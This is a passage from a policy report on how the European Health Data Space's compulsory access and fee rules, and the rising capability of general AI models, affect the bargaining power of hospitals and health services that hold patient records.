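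The median decision took 82 days, which is within the EU's three-month limit. But more than half of the decisions were on amendments, which may be quicker than new permits, and researchers still have to wait for the data after a decision. A company applying for a new permit will probably wait longer than 82 days for its data.

Finland's fees mostly cover the cost of work done. In a draft decree for 2026, the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health (2025) proposed that applicants who withdrew after Findata had started work would pay for that work. The exception is the fee for using Findata's secure environment, which the draft would set on commercial grounds. If that price includes a profit, Finland may have to lower it in 2029, when the EU's cost rule begins.

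Findata provides better evidence about research use of health data than about commercial AI. Permits for coded patient-level data cover scientific research, statistics, official planning and teaching, so a company has to show that training its model counts as one of these. By contrast, the EU's list of permitted purposes explicitly mentions algorithm training. Researchers at VTT, a Finnish research institute, have used Findata to develop a way to recognise strokes quickly, according to ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare*.

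A central authority doesn't necessarily make research easier. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* compares the number of study permits in Finland before and after the new system began in 2020. It reports a median fall of 5.5% between 2020 and 2023 and attributes the decline to the law. The pandemic disrupted research in the same years, so the law's effect is harder to isolate.

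Finland has since loosened its rules. Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* reports complaints that the law was unclear and difficult to apply. Since a 2026 amendment, clinical studies no longer need a permit under the law to use registry data, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*. The change comes as other countries are due to set up authorities similar to Finland's, which was the first.

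### Rules still in preparation

The Commission has to set EU-wide principles for fees, but Article 62 gives no deadline. In the meantime, TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare, has published *Guideline for health data access bodies on fees and penalties* (Baussand and Valieri, 2026), which says it doesn't necessarily reflect the EU's views.

In April 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) set out how the EHDS Board, which promotes consistent application of the rules, will operate. A draft regulation on the cross-border network was open for comment in September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). The draft includes a tool for access bodies to share information about penalties, which would make it harder for a company excluded in France to gain access to data in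 Finland.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a wider reform, could affect trained models more. It would merge several data laws into one, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, warned against changing legal definitions that the EHDS depends on, such as "personal data". If the EU narrowed that definition, access bodies might have to let users take more model weights out of the secure processing environment.

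### Competition or the power to refuse

Supporters expect the public to benefit mainly through better and cheaper products. *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, describes a trusted, competitive system that could help Europe lead in health data. Access fees must be non-discriminatory and must not restrict competition, so a start-up can train on the same records as a large company.

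Access without royalties can be worth more to public hospitals than a share of sales. Suppose Europe's public hospitals use an AI tool on two million scans a year, and the only supplier charges €10 a scan. A 2% royalty on these sales would return €400,000 a year. If cheap access to data let rivals build similar tools and the price fell to €7, the hospitals would save €6 million a year. Any price cut of more than 2% would save them more than the royalty would return.

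But competition at home doesn't give Europe a share of sales abroad. If the same company sold €200 million worth of scans a year in the United States, a 2% royalty would bring in another €4 million. Competition also requires several companies with enough money for computing, clinical trials and regulatory approval.

The main objection is that a hospital can't insist on payment if it can't refuse access. The EU still allows voluntary contracts, but a company that dislikes the royalty a hospital asks for can apply for a permit instead. Hospitals can still charge for things they have no duty to supply, such as specialists' time to label scans or a ward for testing a product. Those services may be valuable, but the fees for them don't compensate hospitals for the records.

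The EU could have kept access cheap and still required companies to offer the finished model to public health systems at a fair price. A fair price is difficult to define for a product with no close competitor. But the preamble already states fair pricing as an aim, and a binding condition in Article 68 would have given access bodies a reason to pursue it.

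## How bargaining power changes as models become more capable

A hospital covered by the European Health Data Space can't withhold its records to get a royalty, because a company can get a permit to train on them. A record holder that can still refuse has more bargaining power, but how much depends on what the company would do without the records. More capable AI lets companies build more valuable products from health records, which should raise their price, but it also gives companies better substitutes, which should lower it.

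### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a trained model is worth $V$ to a company if it uses a hospital's records, and $V_0$ if it uses the best alternative, such as another country's records or a general-purpose model. $V_0$ is the company's outside option, meaning what it gets without a deal. Supplying the records costs the hospital $c$, and no other company wants them. A deal then creates a gain of $V - V_0 - c$. If the two sides split the gain equally, the company pays

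$$P = c + \frac{V - V_0 - c}{2}$$

The table uses invented figures, in millions of pounds.

| | $V$ | $V_0$ | $c$ | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 5 | 32.5 |
| The alternative improves | 100 | 80 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Both models triple in value | 300 | 120 | 5 | 92.5 |

A better alternative cuts the payment by more than half. But when both models triple in value, the payment nearly triples too, because it depends on the difference in pounds between $V$ and $V_0$, which grows from 60 to 180. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the price. If $V_0$ rose to 96 while $V$ stayed at 100, the records would add less value than they cost to supply, and no deal would be worth making.

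The equal split is also an assumption. A hospital that badly needs cash might get only a quarter of the gain, which would reduce the first payment from £32.5 million to £18.75 million.

Nobody seems to have measured $V$ or $V_0$ in money for a public archive. Researchers have measured how accurately models predict, so any conclusion about prices has to be inferred from accuracy. A small gain in accuracy may win a company a large contract, or it may be worth nothing if hospitals are happy with a cheaper product.

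### General models as a substitute for records

In 2023, general-purpose models were a poor substitute for training on hospital records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 language models, with 220 million to 175 billion weights, on three tasks that involved reading clinical notes. Fairly small models trained on hospital notes clearly beat much larger general models working from prompts alone.

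General models have since become very good at medical knowledge. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared them with doctors on 149 primary care cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests, and the physicians scored 66.9. Doctorina, a specialised clinical AI system, scored 89.4, and its difference from Opus could be due to chance. A company that wants to sell this kind of advice may have little need for a hospital's archive.

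Predicting what will happen to a particular patient is harder. In *ReMedi* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted hospital readmission with 63% accuracy when it answered directly and 50% when it reasoned first. A model tuned on patient records reached 90.5%. When asked directly which patients would die, Gemini gave the same answer for almost all of them. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) found that untuned language models did far worse than every model trained on the hospital's records. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

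*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) reports a test of 500 questions about what would happen later in a hospital stay, such as whether a patient would need dialysis. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.699 on the ranking measure used for Comet, and 0.799 after tuning on 6,400 questions drawn from about 700 hospital admissions. GPT-5, a stronger general model, scored 0.795 without any tuning. Hospital notes therefore helped the weaker model a great deal, but a company with access to GPT-5 could have done about as well without them. The test had too few questions to separate the top two scores, and the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose training software they used.

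Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. It scored 0.926 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.902 for a conventional model trained on local patients' outcomes. It did worse at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit, scoring 0.745 against 0.809. The model had no task-specific training, but Lee and colleagues had adapted it on clinical notes from the same Boston hospital that supplied the test patients. The result suggests that a company can do without labelled examples for each task but may still need patient records.

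General models can also reduce the number of records a company needs. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) describes research in which general language models turned patients' records into inputs for prediction and often matched specialised medical models. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that adapted general models usually matched or beat specialist ones on medical images, although the specialists often kept their lead on the types of image they had trained on.

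Researchers have measured a large improvement in general models' medical knowledge. The claim that these models can replace hospital records for predicting what will happen to patients is still inferred from a few small tests, though GPT-5's result makes it more plausible than it was in 2023.

### Synthetic images

A company can also generate training data. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, Google's general image generator, to generate chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. They trained one classifier on these images and another on the same number of real X-rays, then tested both on real X-rays from two other datasets.

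| Test on real images | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, first dataset | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, second dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones | 0.711 | 0.749 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But real images scored higher every time, and a company with a hospital's whole archive could train on many more of them than the matched comparison used. The synthetic X-rays also needed cropping to remove watermarks and odd borders. Without it, the score on the second pneumonia dataset fell to 0.643.

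Results were less reassuring for retinal detachment, where the classifier trained on synthetic images scored 0.963 on a public dataset but only 0.663 on a private one. VisionFM, a model built for eye images, fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, so synthetic training can't fully explain the drop. Peng and colleagues warn that generated images may resemble public test images that the generator was trained on. If so, scores on public data would overstate how well synthetic images can replace real ones.

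Synthetic images can partly replace a scan archive, but synthetic patient histories don't replace real ones, because a generator such as Delphi-2M must first be trained on long, real histories.

### Private archives

Epic's Cosmos is the largest private alternative to a public archive among this report's cases. When Waxler and colleagues trained Comet on a filtered subset of 118 million patients, Cosmos held the records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* later put the total at over 320 million patients, more than five times the population of England. Twenty healthcare organisations were testing the Comet models, which Epic has renamed Curiosity and plans to build into its record software.

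Cosmos gives Epic a strong outside option but does little for other companies, because only health systems that contribute records can use the data. In the bargaining model, $V_0$ might be 80 for Epic and 40 for a start-up that wants the same English records. A public record holder that charged every company the same price would either lose Epic or undercharge the start-up.

Waxler and colleagues point out that Cosmos also has gaps, because patients may get care elsewhere that never appears in it. English GP records should have fewer such gaps, so they could still add information missing from a much larger collection, though no published test has measured how much.

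Other companies are building their own data supply. Ortet, a healthcare AI laboratory, launched in September 2026 with a US$500 million commitment and plans for proprietary data networks, according to *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab* (Pennic, 2026). Ortet could be a customer for public record holders now, but it could later compete with them.

### What real records still add

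Ortet's chief executive, Kyunghyun Cho, also helped write one of the better studies in favour of training on hospital data. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, and 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then tuned it on hospital tasks such as predicting readmission and refused insurance claims. The version with one billion weights did about 4% to 7% better than general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same tuning. Before tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from examples of what happened to a hospital's own patients, and earlier training on records makes those examples more useful.

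Larger models also use more records. Waxler and colleagues trained Comet in three sizes, from 62 million weights to one billion. Accuracy rose with size on nearly every kind of task, and on most tasks it showed no sign of levelling off. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best use of ten times as much computing was a model about 2.2 times as large, trained on about 4.9 times as much data. For Comet, both figures were about 3.3. If either pattern continues, cheaper computing will increase companies' demand for records.

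Sun and colleagues also show what patients might gain. They set each model to raise a false alarm for only 1% of patients who didn't develop a disease. On average across 11 cancers and heart and circulatory conditions, their smallest model flagged 36.9% of the American patients who developed the disease, and their largest flagged 41.5%.

But a company doesn't always need a national archive. Lyu and colleagues trained TWICE, their intensive care model, on 127,332 patients from a single American health system. It scored 0.836 on average across 19 tasks, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional models, and it also worked well on patients from other hospitals. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) pooled intensive care records from three American health systems, which raised the average score only from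 0.810 to 0.816. For common events in intensive care, one large hospital group may therefore be able to undercut a country. A national archive should have a bigger advantage for rare diseases and for illnesses that develop over decades, but neither study tested that.

Records of treatment and its results may be the hardest data to replace. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, reviewed the training data of 20 medical models. Most had learned about treatment from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Only four were trained on records of real treatments and the patients' outcomes, and none of these had more than about a billion weights. One of the larger models was trained on genetic and outcome data from UK Biobank, but not on treatment data. Developers don't always disclose their training data clearly, so the review may have missed some cases, but the gap is wide enough to be convincing.

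A model trained on health records may not learn what treatments do. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to patients whose pressure is falling, so a model may learn to associate the drug with low pressure. Lyu and colleagues checked for this by adding a treatment to a patient's record, then adding the opposite one instead. TWICE reproduced known side effects, but when it forecast the measurement that the treatment was meant to correct, the wrong treatment shifted the forecast in much the same way as the right one. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. A health service that can run trials and link them to its records could therefore offer companies evidence about treatment effects that neither a general model nor routine records provide. This is an inference, but such evidence would be a better basis for a high price than the number of patients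 in an archive.

### Before and after training

If a hospital refuses access before training, the company is left with $V_0$. Once the company has the weights, a refusal only stops it from improving them. Suppose the trained model is worth £100 million with fresh records and £90 million without them. With the same £5 million supply cost, the equal split now gives the hospital £7.5 million, compared with £32.5 million before training. Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples worked because vaccine makers kept needing new ones.

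Agreeing all later payments before training begins protects both the hospital and the company. If the weights can't leave the hospital's computing environment, the hospital could wait until the company has spent £20 million on training and then demand a higher price. A company that expected this would spend less on the model or pay less for access. A fixed royalty or yearly charge in the first contract removes that risk for both sides.

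Health services regain some leverage when a company needs to adapt its model to local patients. The model that Lee and colleagues tested was good at ranking patients by their risk of death, but its predicted risks were off by an average of 29 percentage points. Using the outcomes of 50 to 200 local patients to adjust the model cut the error to less than one point. Almost any hospital could supply 200 records, so a single hospital can't charge much for them. A national service that sets the same terms for all its hospitals has more bargaining power.

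Testing gives a health service more to bargain with. It could keep some records out of all training and charge companies to test their products on them. The fall from 0.963 to 0.663 on private eye images shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on public test data. Regulators may also want evidence from patients like those a product will serve. DeepMind's eye-scan system, which made far more mistakes on images from another manufacturer's scanners, shows why such evidence matters. But a service that earns royalties from a product has a financial reason to pass it, so a separate body should run the tests.

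### The health service as a buyer

A public health service can also use its spending to strengthen its bargaining position. Suppose a company's alternative model is worth £80 million, of which £30 million would come from sales to the health service. If the service buys only from companies that accept its benefit-sharing terms, the alternative's value falls to £50 million. In the bargaining model, the payment for the records then rises from £12.5 million to £27.5 million.

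Hospitals can get favourable terms as customers without offering their records for training. Sheba, an Israeli hospital, will get early access to OpenAI's newest models for research, and OpenAI won't train on the hospital's data, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI*. This is one agreement with a prominent hospital, and a small hospital might not get the same terms.

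In the United States, Epic, the main supplier of health record software, has much of the influence over purchasing. *Redesign Health Study* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 71% of 112 health system executives surveyed had an "Epic-first" approach to buying AI. According to HIT Consultant, more than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI. When hospitals turn to Epic first, other developers can expect fewer sales and so have less reason to pay for training data.

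These figures describe American hospitals, and England differs because the NHS pays for most care. But NHS trusts often buy separately, and a company can ignore one trust's refusal if the others keep buying. Trusts would have to buy together to get the leverage that the NHS's size could give them.

### Whether unlearning would give a hospital leverage

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. Retraining the model without those records is certain to work. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. The obvious check is to compare the result with a model trained without the records, which requires the retraining these methods were meant to avoid.

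A right to demand unlearning is worth more to some record holders than to others. Retraining may be cheap for a large company. The biggest Comet model took about 70 times as much computing as a run that Sun and colleagues estimate at 1,280 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Retraining it would therefore take about 90,000 hours and cost about US$180,000 at an assumed US$2 an hour. The strength of the threat depends mostly on how much worse the new model would be. If one of Comet's 310 health systems withdrew, Epic would probably notice little difference. If a national health service withdrew the only records a model had trained on, the company would be back to $V_0$.

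The contract would also have to cover copies of the model and any second model trained on its outputs. A hospital can't easily find these, so it shouldn't accept a lower upfront payment in exchange for the right to have its records unlearned.

### Training without moving the records

In federated training, each hospital trains its own copy of a model and sends the weights, not the records, to a central server. The server combines them and returns the result for another round. The standard method takes an average in which larger hospitals count for more:

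$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of weights from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is its number of training records and $n$ is the total for all hospitals.

Burkhart and colleagues tested federated training on 122,251 intensive care stays at the same three health systems. The best federated methods performed almost as well as training on pooled records, usually within 5 to 10 rounds. Hospitals with few records gained the most. Once a hospital had about 3,000 training examples of its own, a model trained on them alone was competitive with the shared one.

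In federated training, the records stay at each hospital, but a company that runs the server still has the finished model, just as it would after ordinary training. A hospital can leave between rounds, but after the tenth round the company would lose little if it did. To keep their leverage, the hospitals would need to run the server themselves and license the model jointly. Large hospitals have less reason to join such a group because they can build good models alone, but their records would give it the most bargaining power.

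### Public ownership of the weights

A health service can avoid most of these problems by training the model itself. Computing is affordable for models that predict events from coded records. Lyu and colleagues trained TWICE in about 32 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, which would cost about US$128 at an assumed US$4 an hour. A large model that combined scans, notes and genetic data would cost far more, judging by Ortet's US$500 million.

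Having its own model also gives a health service an outside option. Suppose the health service could get £20 million of value from its own model, and would give up that value if it took a company's product instead. In the first example, the two sides would then divide a gain of £35 million, and the company would have to cover the £20 million as well as the supply cost, so the payment would rise from £32.5 million to £42.5 million. The health service's model would have this effect even if it were worse than the company's, as long as it was good enough to use.

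Owning a model's weights adds to a health service's bargaining power only if the service has the staff, permissions and regulatory approval to use them. NHS England, for example, owned the weights of Foresight and kept them secure, but no hospital could use the model.

### Competition between countries

A country's bargaining power also depends on whether companies can use another country's records instead. Sun and colleagues provide some of the only direct evidence on this. They trained one version of their model on records from Taiwan and another on American records, then tuned both on American patients and tested them on other American patients.

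| First stage of training | Average score on American patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| Taiwanese records | 0.898 |
| American records | 0.910 |
| Both | 0.912 |

Taiwanese records brought a little more than half of the improvement that American ones did. This comparison probably overstates how well foreign records usually substitute for local ones, because the American version had only 100 million tokens of records, repeated 60 times, while the Taiwanese version had six billion. A company with a larger American archive would have had less to gain from Taiwanese records. Every version also needed data from American patients for tuning. Delphi-2M lost accuracy when it moved from British to Danish records, which is further evidence that countries' records aren't interchangeable.

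However, more capable AI may make it easier to replace one country's health records with another's. Countries record the same drug or disease under different codes, and matching these codes used to take experts a lot of work. Sun and colleagues used a language model to match many of them. As the matching improves, companies will be able to switch between countries' records more easily, and $V_0$ will rise.

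A country that charges a royalty may then lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose a company could pay £10 million for another country's records and build a model worth £90 million. That alternative would leave it with £80 million, so it would pay England only £12.5 million for records that make the model worth £100 million. The EU's compulsory access will strengthen this alternative from 2029. Countries could agree on a minimum royalty, but each would be tempted to undercut the others to attract AI companies. A country has more control over the terms for selling to its own health service, because companies can't avoid those terms by training abroad.

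### Concentration among AI companies

New buyers such as Ortet should help the public bodies that hold health records. Because records can be licensed more than once, a health service could collect from several companies, although each would pay less if their products competed. But if only one company can build a certain kind of model, it can delay until the health service accepts a smaller share of the gain.

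Concentration can also reduce the payment when the buyer isn't the dominant company. Suppose a start-up trains on public records but can reach hospitals only through a dominant supplier's software, and the supplier takes 30% of the start-up's sales. In the first example, $V$ falls from 100 to 70 and $V_0$ from 40 to 28, so the payment for the records drops by £9 million, from £32.5 million to £23.5 million, even though the supplier wasn't part of the negotiation. A public health service could prevent some of this loss by requiring its software suppliers to connect other companies' models on equal terms.
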